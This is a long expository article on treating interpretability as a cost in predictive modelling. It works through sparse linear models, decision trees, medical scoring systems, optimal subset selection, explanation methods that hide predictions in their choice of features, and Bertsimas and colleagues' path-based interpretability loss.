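# Interpretability as a user-dependent cost, and what it costs in predictive accuracy

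## Predictive models and the people who need to understand them

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a predictive model. A predictive model is a rule, usually one that an algorithm has derived from data, that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Lenders use models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to notice which patients are getting worse, and American courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Some of these rules would fit on an index card, while others have thousands of branching questions or millions of coefficients, and nobody can follow them by reading.

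Most models in practical use come from supervised learning, the setting that Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, takes for his discussion of the subject. The algorithm works through a large set of past cases, each with its inputs and the correct output (scans, say, with a record of which ones showed a cancerous tumour), and returns a model that predicts the output for new cases. To choose one model over another it needs a score. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, write M for the set of models on offer and give each model m in the set a cost c(m), which is larger the worse the model does at its task. This is the model's predictive cost. When the prediction is a number, a common choice is the mean squared error over n cases,

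c(m) = (1/n) × Σ (prediction for case i − true value for case i)²

and when the prediction is a category, c(m) can simply be the number of cases that the model puts in the wrong one. Training a model means searching M for a member with a low cost.

Low error on the training cases is weak evidence that a model will predict new cases well. A rule that stored every past case and its answer would make no mistakes on those cases but be useless for the next one. Practitioners therefore split their data at random, train the model on one part, and compute its error both on that part (the training error) and on the part they held back (the test error). Test error is the better guide to future performance, but only if future cases resemble the data. In Lipton's example, the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs. A classifier trained on some of these pictures may label everything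 orange a basketball, and its test error will still be low because the held-back pictures contain no other orange objects.

### Two small models and a black box

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Bertsimas and colleagues give a toy example that estimates a child's age from height and weight, with both inputs normalised (put on a common scale):

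age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

For a child who measures 1 on both scales, the model predicts 2.12 − 0.94 = 1.18. Its mean squared error is 0.25, against 2.04 for a model with both coefficients at zero. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce its predictions, but interpreting the coefficients correctly takes more care. The weight coefficient is negative even though heavier children tend to be older, because height and weight are correlated (0.9) and the coefficient describes how age varies with weight among children of the same height. Among those children, the heavier ones are younger on average.

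With a decision tree, the user answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a very small one, which an algorithm called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

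1. Is the person a man aged 18 to 20? If yes, predict arrest.
2. If not, is the person aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences? If yes, predict arrest.
3. If not, does the person have more than three prior offences? If yes, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Strictly speaking, this is a rule list, a tree that branches on one side only. At the second question, it predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences. It predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old with the same record. A tree's cost can be measured by counting its errors. Bertsimas and colleagues use a tree with three splits that puts 2 of 50 iris flowers in the wrong species, so its cost is 2.

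A black box is a model whose workings its users cannot follow. According to Rudin, this may be because the model is too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that is hard to follow because it is complex. The system combines 250 decision trees, each up to six questions deep, and uses 87 features of a card transaction. A person could follow any one of the trees, but might have to answer 1,500 questions to retrace a single decision by hand.

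Lipton points out that a linear model with very many inputs, or a deep enough tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, so a model's type alone does not determine whether it is interpretable. He divides transparency into three properties: a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, and the training procedure is well understood. The age model has the first property, but that negative coefficient makes it doubtful that it has the second.

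### Who needs to understand what

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. In the appendix to *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) collect conflicting definitions from thirteen works. Some treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others distinguish them sharply. Some definitions concern how the whole model works, and others what caused a single decision. One of the thirteen, by Berente and colleagues, makes interpretability depend on the reader, so a model may be interpretable to one person and not to another. This definition is the most useful here because the people who deal with models want such different things from them.

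A nurse on a hospital ward in England may have to calculate a patient's National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians sets out the method in *The National Early Warning Score*. Each of six routine measurements, such as pulse and temperature, gets points according to how far it is from normal, and the nurse adds these up, with 2 more if the patient needs extra oxygen. The nurse doesn't need to know how the committee chose the thresholds, but does have to get the sum right during a busy shift. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how hospitals respond to deteriorating patients, cites a study in which staff miscalculated the score for 18.9% of patients. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* cites earlier research that found that error rates depend on how complex the scoring system is. A model that is too complicated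 for its user can therefore lose accuracy in use, whatever its test error.

A refused loan applicant wants to know why this application failed, whether the lender relied on a false premise, and what would have changed the outcome, such as having $1,000 less debt. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this kind of knowledge local interpretability, as opposed to global interpretability, which is knowledge of the patterns in the model overall.

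When a bank's fraud-detection model blocks a payment, compliance officers must be able to reconstruct the reasoning long afterwards and defend it to a regulator. The bank's analysts need a few quick reasons that help them decide whether to override the block. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formal documentation auditors ask for may conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

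Finally, developers need to understand models to find their faults. Rudin describes how Zech and colleagues discovered that their neural network for reading X-rays was picking up the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Finding faults may be the most common use of explanations, since a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), found that organisations often keep explanations in-house for troubleshooting rather than show them to users.

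These users have different aims, and Lipton lists those he finds in the research literature. Trust is the most common and the vaguest. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a low test error should be enough, and interpretability adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, people will also care which cases the model gets wrong and whether a human would have got them right. Other researchers hope for clues about causes, although supervised learning finds only associations. Some want the model to inform a human decision-maker, or want to check that it is fair. Lipton's remaining aim is transferability, meaning that the model should still work when conditions change. He cites a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The association was presumably real, because hospitals treated those patients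 more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Lipton concludes from this list that people ask for interpretability when the predictive objective leaves out something they care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim largely agree. They call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify and reason about. Some models therefore need no explaining. Nobody asks how a machine sorts letters by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm and long use has shown that it works well.

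### Explanations fitted afterwards

People can understand the models discussed so far directly, at least if the models are small enough. The alternative is to keep a black box and fit an explanation to it afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. This may be a simpler model that imitates the black box, either everywhere or only near one case. It may also be a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the output, or a list of similar past cases. Lipton sees an advantage in this approach because the black box keeps all its predictive performance. He adds that people's explanations of their own decisions may also be post hoc.

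Rudin objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If the simple model matched the black box on every case, it could replace the black box. If it agrees on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. The simple model can also match predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a black box predicts arrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An imitation that uses race instead could reproduce most of its predictions, but a defendant would then get a false explanation of a high score. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* also cites recent findings that explanation methods systematically disagree when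 applied to the same predictions of the same black box.

How much this objection matters again depends on the user. It is close to decisive for applicants and auditors, who rely on the stated reason being the true one. A developer can manage with a rough explanation, since drawing attention to the word "portable" is enough to prompt a proper check. Rudin grants that even an explanation model would have exposed that fault. She also denies that an understandable model must be less accurate than a black box, though this is still disputed.

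### Testing whether people understand

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to evaluate a claim that a model or an explanation is interpretable. The most direct is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. A natural baseline is how well explanations written by other people help with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation also uses human subjects but simplifies the task, so that lay people can take part and the study costs less. A subject might be given an input and an explanation and asked to predict the model's output, or to say what change to the input would produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher computes a formal property, such as the number of splits in a decision tree, as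 a proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy.

Researchers often skip testing with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because their search picked up only papers with a phrase such as "human feedback" or "user interview" in the title or abstract. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences that found tests with users in one paper out of five. Even at that rate, most claims of interpretability rest on a proxy or on the researcher's own impression. Several of the human studies asked subjects little more than a yes-or-no question about whether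 they found the method explainable. One proxy is also unlikely to work everywhere. When Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, let human subjects steer the choice of model, the results tended towards different proxies on different datasets.

### Difficulty as a cost

Once researchers have settled on a proxy, Doshi-Velez and Kim remark, what remains is an optimisation problem. Bertsimas and colleagues build on this idea. Beside the predictive cost c(m) they set a second number, the interpretability loss L(m), which is higher the harder the model is to understand, and they look for the model that solves

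minimise c(m) over all m in M, subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

where ℓ is the greatest difficulty that the application allows.

L(m) has to measure only how hard it is for someone to understand the model well enough to check for things like fairness or safety. This is narrower than measuring fairness or safety directly, and experiments with people can in principle estimate it. That is a reply to the possible objection that people turned to interpretability because they could not write down everything they cared about, and are now being asked to write down interpretability.

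The formula does not specify who that someone is. An analyst with a queue of blocked payments and a compliance officer with a week to prepare a file may need to understand the same 250 trees, but they have different questions, knowledge and amounts of time. The model therefore has a different interpretability loss for each of them, and the most accurate model within the analyst's limit may not be the most accurate one within the officer's.

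## Counting a model's parts

The simplest interpretability loss is a count of the parts a user has to take in. For a linear model, L(m) is the number of nonzero coefficients, and statisticians call a model sparse when this number is small. For a rule list it is the number of rules, and for a decision tree it is usually the number of splits. Some researchers instead count a tree's leaves, the end points where it gives its prediction, but a tree of yes-or-no questions always has one more leaf than splits. The age model has a loss of 2, and the iris tree and the Broward County list each have a loss of 3.

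Because a count of parts is well defined, optimisation software can work with it directly. For several kinds of model, the software can prove that it has found the most accurate one of a given size.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model whose coefficients are small whole numbers, so that people can use it by adding up points. The early warning score that nurses calculate is an example. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) traces the idea back to a 1928 model of parole violations. It includes CHADS₂, which doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke. A patient gets 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for an earlier stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% with no points to 18.2% with six.

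A panel of experts chose those points without fitting them to data. The designers of other scores fitted an ordinary statistical model first and then rounded its coefficients, which can make the predictions worse. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, developed a method called SLIM that searches directly for the best whole-number points. They used it with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital to build a screening score for obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep:

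| Patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The score predicts apnoea if the total is above 1. A man of 65 with no other risk factor gets 4 points, so the score predicts apnoea. A woman of 45 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 33 gets 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, so it predicts no apnoea.

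The apnoea score has five non-zero coefficients. A rival model for the same patients has three (0.13 for snoring, 0.12 for high blood pressure and −0.26 for being female), but few people could apply it in their heads. Counting coefficients doesn't measure that difficulty. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues suggest a variant that counts each point as a separate step in building the score. By this measure, CHADS₂ has a loss of 6 and the apnoea score has a loss of 18.

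### Finding the best model of a given size

Best subset selection is the search for the best linear model that uses k out of p features. Trying every subset is feasible only for small problems. There are 237,336 ways to choose 5 of the 33 features in the sleep data, but about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

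Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, write it as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each coefficient βᵢ gets a switch zᵢ that is either 0 or 1, and the programme minimises the squared error subject to

−M zᵢ ≤ βᵢ ≤ M zᵢ for every feature i, and z₁ + z₂ + … + zₚ ≤ k

where M is at least as large as any coefficient in the best model. If a switch is 0, its coefficient has to be 0 as well, and at most k switches can be 1. The software then searches by branch and bound. It splits the problem in two by fixing one switch on in one half and off in the other, and computes for each half a lower bound on the error of any model in it. It can discard a half whose bound is worse than the best model found so far. Once no remaining half could hold anything better, the software has proved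 that the model it has is the best of its size. If someone stops it early, the gap between the bound and the best model limits how much better any other model could be.

In 2015 the standard statistical packages could not handle more than about 30 features. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder solved problems with hundreds of features and thousands of cases in minutes, helped by decades of improvement in solvers and computers. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) reports proving in 151 seconds which 10-feature model was best, given 16,000 candidate features. The data were synthetic, but Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, did not finish the same problem in two hours. Run times still get much longer as the number of features in the model grows, according to *ParaDeAl* (2026). This matters less for interpretability than for other uses,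 because the models people want to read are small.

For trees, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues adapt an integer programme by Bertsimas and Dunn. It starts from a full tree of fixed depth, and its variables set whether each possible split is used, which feature it tests and at what threshold. Requiring exactly k splits to be used gives the best tree with k splits. They warn that such programmes may not scale to large problems. The common alternative, choosing one split at a time, is fast but can miss the best tree. For rule lists, CORELS, the algorithm behind the Broward County list, searches for a provably optimal list.

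SLIM also requires the coefficients to be whole numbers, for example between −10 and 10, and minimises the share of cases that the score gets wrong. RiskSLIM (2016) produces scores that give a probability, as CHADS₂ does, so it minimises a measure of how badly those probabilities fit the outcomes. On a hard synthetic problem with 20 features and 50,000 cases, a standard algorithm still had a poor score after six hours, while RiskSLIM's algorithm found a good one after 9 minutes and the best one after 234 minutes. *FasterRisk* (2022) aims to find good scores within a few minutes on a small personal computer, and returns a large collection of them with nearly the same accuracy.

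The proof of optimality matters for measuring how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model interpretable. If a small model predicts badly, the size limit may be to blame, or the algorithm may have missed a better model of the same size. Ustun and Rudin point out that a practitioner who uses approximate methods cannot tell which. On the sleep data, they compared SLIM with the Lasso, a popular method that penalises the total size of the coefficients instead of their number because that makes the problem much easier. The doctors wanted at most five features, at most 20% false alarms and no coefficient that contradicted medical knowledge. On patients held back from training, the best Lasso model that met these requirements detected 29.3% of apnoea cases, and SLIM detected 61.4%. The Lasso model also raised fewer false alarms (8.6% against 20.9%), so the detection rates are not strictly comparable,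 but the Lasso needed at least eight features to detect as many cases as SLIM did with five. Someone who had tried only the Lasso would have blamed the five-feature limit for missed cases that were largely due to the Lasso itself.

### A limit or a price

All of this assumes that someone has set the limit ℓ in advance. The other common formulation puts a price on complexity instead:

minimise c(m) + λL(m)

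Here λ is the most extra error that the user would accept in return for removing one part from the model. If c(m) is the share of cases that the model gets wrong and λ is 0.01, a sixth feature is worth adding only if it reduces the errors by more than 1% of all cases, or at least 20 of the 1,922 patients in the sleep data. The value of λ also sets a loose upper limit on the model's size. At 0.01 per feature, a model with more than 100 features would have a higher total penalty than a model with no features that got every case wrong.

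Weighing each feature's benefit makes sense when every extra feature requires another blood test, while a fixed limit on the number of features makes more sense when, for example, the form has room for only five lines.

The two do not always lead to the same models. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model is better on one of the two measures, error and complexity, without being worse on the other. Suppose that the best models of size 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.10. All three are on the front, because each larger model is more accurate than the ones before it. The table gives c(m) + λL(m) for each of them at three values of λ:

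| Size | Error | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.200 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The model of size 2 never has the lowest total. Its total is lower than size 1's only if 0.19 + 2λ < 0.20 + λ, which requires λ < 0.01. It is lower than size 3's only if 0.19 + 2λ < 0.10 + 3λ, which requires λ > 0.09, so no λ meets both conditions. The penalty selects size 3 when λ is below 0.05 and size 1 when λ is above 0.05, and those two tie at 0.05. The constraint "size at most 2" selects the model of size 2, because it rules out size 3 and 0.19 is less than 0.20.

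On a graph of error against size, the straight line from the first model to the third passes through an error of 0.15 at size 2. The middle model, with an error of 0.19, lies above that line, so minimizing a weighted sum of error and size can never select it. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues warn that their own weighted-sum method also misses any part of the front that is not convex.

In this example the gap does little harm, because a user who can manage only two parts would get an error of 0.20 instead of 0.19. But if the middle model had an error of 0.151, it would still lie just above the line and no λ would select it. The user would then get the size-1 model, whose error is almost five percentage points higher.

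A penalty is also harder to use in practice than a limit. For best subset selection, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder note that there is no clear correspondence between the penalty λ and the limit k. An analyst who wants the best score for every size up to d can solve d problems, one for each limit, but cannot know in advance which d values of λ would produce all the sizes. The limit is therefore the safer formulation for measuring how much predictive accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable.

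An analyst can use both a penalty and a constraint. For the sleep score, Ustun and Rudin set a limit of five features and a λ so small that no feature would be removed if that reduced accuracy. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) starts from a general form that contains a penalty and a constraint, and leaves it to experts in each industry to decide what goes into them. For insurance pricing, it adopts six requirements, including sparsity and an exact description of how each factor affects the price.

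### What counts as one part

Two trees with three splits each may not be equally easy to follow, depending on the order in which a person reads the splits. A more basic problem with counting parts is that the count depends on what the analyst chooses to call a feature.

Suppose we define a new feature, "growth index", as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight. The age model then becomes age = growth index, and its interpretability loss falls from 2 to 1, although its predictions are the same and nobody understands it any better. Any linear model can be reduced to a single part this way, so a count is meaningful only if people have agreed on the list of features beforehand.

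Real engineered features, which are quantities computed from the raw data, are less blatant but raise the same difficulty. A doctor may find ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms easier to follow than three features such as the logarithm of a ratio of two blood values, even though the model with three features counts as simpler. Engineered features can also be easy to follow, as with body mass index (weight divided by the square of height), which doctors use every day. It takes up two of the five rows in the apnoea score, but the doctor has to look up only one number for both.

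SLIM partly solves this problem by allowing a separate penalty for each feature. If the penalty for feature A is 0.02 higher than that for feature B, SLIM will use A in place of B only if this improves accuracy on the training data by more than two percentage points. With a penalty of 1 unit for each familiar question and 4 for each engineered feature, the doctor's ten questions would total 10 and the three features 12, so the questions would correctly rank as easier to understand. But SLIM doesn't supply these penalties, so someone has to find out from the users how much harder the unfamiliar features are.

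People can misjudge how a model's parts combine even when the parts are few and familiar. Ustun and Rudin report that their medical collaborators summarised the apnoea score as a simple rule. The rule predicts apnoea for men who are aged 60 or over, have high blood pressure, or have a body mass index of 30 or more. It predicts apnoea for women who have a body mass index of 40 or more and are either aged 60 or over or have high blood pressure. The rule is correct for men but omits a case for women. A woman aged 60 or over with high blood pressure gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points even with no points for body mass index, which is enough for the model to predict apnoea. The specialists had helped to design this five-line model, yet the published summary is wrong for a group of patients that a sleep clinic is likely to see.

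### Predictions hidden in the choice of features

The models discussed so far use the same features for every case. Some explanation methods instead choose a few features separately for each case, so a doctor looking at an X-ray sees only the regions that mattered for that patient. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that do this with two neural networks. One, the selector, receives the whole input and picks some features. The other, the predictor, makes the prediction from those features alone, with the rest blanked out. Developers train the two together to predict accurately, with either a limit or a penalty on the number of features selected.

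The weakness is that the predictor also receives information about which features the selector picked. Suppose the task is to recognise a handwritten digit in a 784-pixel image. The selector can identify the digit from the full image and then reveal the third pixel for a 3 and the seventh for a 7. The predictor can then infer the digit from the pixel's position, whatever its colour. There are 785 ways to reveal at most one pixel, and the code needs only ten. Jethani and colleagues prove that a penalty on the number of selected features rewards this kind of code. If the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution never selects more than one feature. Where the answer is uncertain, the two networks can encode probabilities in the same way, since there are more than 300,000 ways to reveal up to two pixels.

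Jethani and colleagues built a test called EVAL-X to detect such codes. They train a third network on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being blanked out, whatever the input shows. The pattern of blanks then carries no information, so the network has to learn from the features themselves. Its accuracy on the selected features indicates how much those features reveal. Retraining an ordinary predictor on the selections would not detect the codes, because the new predictor could learn them too.

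L2X, a published two-network method, recognised 96.0% of digits from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. Under EVAL-X, its accuracy was 11.4%, slightly above the 10% or so expected from random guessing. When L2X was used to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones on chest X-rays, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

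The same methods also tend to omit features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, may make a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. Selecting the scan already signals to the predictor that troponin was abnormal, so the selector can shorten the explanation by omitting troponin. On three synthetic datasets with such a feature, three such methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every case.

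Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predictor on randomly blanked inputs, as in EVAL-X, and trains the selector to work with that predictor. A code is then useless because the predictor was never trained to decode one. REAL-X recognised 93.8% of digits, or 86.7% when evaluated with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, while L2X had the worst, 3.57. A drawback is that on one synthetic dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for a rival method.

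A limit on complexity works only if the count includes everything that contributes to the prediction. In L2X, the count covered one pixel and left out the selector, the neural network that did the classifying. A scoring system cannot hide predictions in this way because it uses the same five features for every patient, so the choice of features carries no information about any one patient. A tree uses different features for different cases, but the user can read the questions that lead to them.

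### One count for every user

Even a complete count of a model's parts doesn't account for who is reading the model. Ustun and Rudin defend small models by citing a psychologist's estimate that people in general can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. The doctors at the sleep laboratory influenced the size of their score only by setting the limit ℓ to five, so that colleagues could understand the model quickly.

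Changing ℓ can account for a user who has more time or patience, but not for users who disagree about which of two models is easier. The doctor who prefers ten familiar questions may work with a statistician who finds the three engineered features easier, but a count ranks the two models the same way for both.

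## The cost of building a model up in steps

Counting parts remains the usual way to judge whether people can understand a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, finds general agreement that people can follow rules, scores, regressions and decision trees with few parameters. But some practitioners prefer a deeper tree because they can justify it more convincingly, according to earlier work cited by Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*.

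A count can also tie two models that readers would not find equally clear. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two trees that distinguish two species of iris by the length and width of their petals. Both trees have three splits and put 2 of 50 flowers in the wrong species. The table shows how many flowers each tree gets wrong as the reader adds its splits one at a time:

| Tree | After 1 split | After 2 splits | After 3 splits |
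|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" tree | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "Bad" tree | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Someone who has read only the first question of the good tree already has a fairly accurate rule. The first question of the bad tree uses a different threshold for petal width and makes almost twice as many mistakes, which a person who knows irises might find puzzling. *The Price of Interpretability* develops an interpretability loss that accounts for this difference.

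### Steps and paths

People usually take in a model piece by piece. They read a linear model one coefficient at a time and a tree from the top down. To formalise this, Bertsimas and colleagues define a step neighbourhood S, where S(m) is the set of models one simple step away from model m. For linear models, a step can change a single coefficient. For trees, a step replaces one leaf with a split that has two leaves. For clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups, a step divides one group in two. The analyst can define steps differently, as long as every model has at least one possible next step, even if that step changes nothing.

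An interpretable path of length K is a sequence of K models in which each is one step from the one before:

mₖ ∈ S(mₖ₋₁) for k = 1, 2, …, K

The path starts from a base model m₀, usually the simplest possible, such as a linear model with every coefficient at zero, a tree with no splits, or a single group that contains every case. It ends at the model the user needs to understand.

Many paths can lead to the same model. Bertsimas and colleagues first give each path an interpretability loss, and then define the loss of a model as that of its best path:

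L(m) = the lowest loss of any path that ends at m

If no path leads to m, its loss is infinite. The definition is based on the best possible explanation of a model, so explaining the model badly doesn't increase its loss.

The simplest loss for a path is its number of steps, which reproduces the familiar counts of coefficients, splits and groups. A linear model with five non-zero coefficients takes five steps, because each step can set only one of them. A tree takes one step per split. In clustering, dividing the data into K groups takes K − 1 steps from a single group. Bertsimas and colleagues give the loss as K, but the difference of one does not affect the ranking. Finding the most accurate linear model within K steps is the same problem as best subset selection. The equivalent problem for trees is finding the best tree with K splits, and for clustering it is the K-means problem of finding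 the K groups whose members lie closest to their group's centre.

Both iris trees take three steps to build, so this loss is still the same for both. To distinguish them, the loss has to include the errors of the models along the path.

### Four ways to build up a small model

The model that estimates a child's age from height and weight has only two coefficients, 2.12 and −0.94, but there are many ways to build it up. The table shows three of them and a fourth path that ends at a different model. Each pair of numbers gives the coefficients for height and weight.

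| Path | Models in order | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2.12, 0), (2.12, −0.94) | 1.13, 0.25 |
| B | (0, −0.94), (2.12, −0.94) | 4.74, 0.25 |
| C | (1.70, 0), (1.70, −0.94), (2.12, −0.94) | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 |
| G | (1.27, 0), (1.27, −0.18) | 0.42, 0.39 |

Path A introduces height and then weight, each with its final coefficient. Path B introduces them in the opposite order, so its first model predicts that heavier children are younger. That model's error is 4.74, more than twice the 2.04 of a model with both coefficients at zero. The weight coefficient of −0.94 describes how age varies with weight among children of the same height, so it makes sense only once height is in the model. If weight were the only feature, its best coefficient would be about +0.97.

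In path C, the height coefficient starts at 1.70 and rises to 2.12 when weight is added. The smaller coefficient works better in a model without weight because taller children also tend to be heavier, so the height coefficient has to account for both height and weight. The first model is therefore much better than the first model in path A, but the user has to learn the height coefficient twice.

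Path G is greedy, so each step makes the single change that reduces the error most. The first step gives height a coefficient of about 1.27. With that coefficient fixed, the best coefficient for weight is about −0.18. Path G has the best possible first model, but after two steps its error is 0.39, compared with 0.25 for path A.

Path A is clearly better than path B, since its first model is more accurate and their second models are the same. Bertsimas and colleagues say the choice between A and G is much harder and depends on the user. Many other two-step paths lie between A and G, and among them, the more accurate the first model is, the less accurate the second.

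### Two conditions on the loss

Bertsimas and colleagues record the errors along a path in a cost sequence, an infinite list that gives the error of each model after the base model, in order, followed by zeros. The cost sequence is 1.13, 0.25, 0, 0, … for path A and 0.60, 0.43, 0.25, 0, … for path C.

They call an interpretability loss coherent if it meets two conditions for any two paths:

1. If the paths have the same cost sequence, they have the same loss.
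2. If one path's cost is no higher than the other's at every step, its loss is no higher either.

The second condition implies the first, because two equal sequences are each no higher than the other. It also means that under any coherent loss, path A is at least as interpretable as path B, and the good iris tree's path is at least as interpretable as the bad one's. The number of steps is a coherent loss that gives A and B the same value, which the condition allows.

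Neither condition ranks A against C or G, because in each pair one path has the lower error at the first step and the other at the second. But G has a lower cost than C at every step: 0.42 against 0.60, then 0.39 against 0.43, then 0 against 0.25. Under every coherent loss, G is therefore at least as interpretable as C, although C ends at the more accurate model.

The zeros at the end of the sequence favor short paths. Every real model has an error above zero, so removing the last step of a path replaces a positive error with a zero and can never raise the path's loss.

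### Weighting the steps

A simple way to satisfy both conditions is to add up the errors along the path, each multiplied by a weight that is not negative:

L = α₁c(m₁) + α₂c(m₂) + … = Σ αₖc(mₖ)

The weight αₖ sets how much the accuracy of the k-th model matters. This is very flexible, but nobody wants to choose an endless list of weights, so Bertsimas and colleagues propose αₖ = γᵏ, which leaves a single number γ to choose:

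L = γc(m₁) + γ²c(m₂) + γ³c(m₃) + …

If γ is 1, every step counts equally. If it is above 1, later steps count more, and if it is below 1, earlier steps do.

With γ = 1, the good iris tree has a loss of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The path shown for the bad tree has a loss of 7 + 4 + 2 = 13. Taking its second and third splits in the opposite order gives 7 + 5 + 2 = 14, so the bad tree's loss is 13, the lower of the two.

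The ranking of the four paths in the age example depends on γ:

| Path | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| B | 2.43 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| C | 0.44 | 1.28 | 299 |
| G | 0.31 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

Paths A and C lead to the same model, so the choice between them is only about how to explain it. C is better when γ is below about 1.14. Above that, A is better because the loss added by C's third step outweighs C's better start. At γ = 1, no path to the age model has a lower loss than C, so the model's own loss is 1.28. Path G has a lower loss than A until γ reaches about 5. Beyond that, A's more accurate final model makes up for its poor first one.

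Theorem 1 of *The Price of Interpretability* shows that when γ is very large, a model that needs fewer steps always has a lower loss than one that needs more, and between models that need equally many steps, the more accurate one has the lower loss. For example, the loss of a three-step model includes γ³ times a positive error, while the loss of a two-step model contains no power of γ above γ². As γ grows, the γ³ term eventually exceeds all the other terms, however inaccurate the two-step model is. If both models need two steps, the γ² terms dominate, so the model with the smaller final error has the lower loss.

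When γ is very small, the ranking of two paths depends on the first step at which their errors differ. Suppose that two paths have equal errors until step j, where one has a lower error. Dividing the difference between their losses by γʲ leaves the difference in error at step j, plus terms that shrink to zero with γ. The path with the lower error at step j therefore has the lower loss once γ is small enough, whatever happens later. Alphabetical order works the same way, ranking two words by the first letter that differs. This favours greedy paths because they have the lowest possible error at the first step. The formal statement is only that the difference between the losses has a limit of at least zero, which is trivially true because both losses shrink to zero as γ does. The proof establishes the stronger result, that the path with the lower error at step j has the lower loss for every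 sufficiently small γ.

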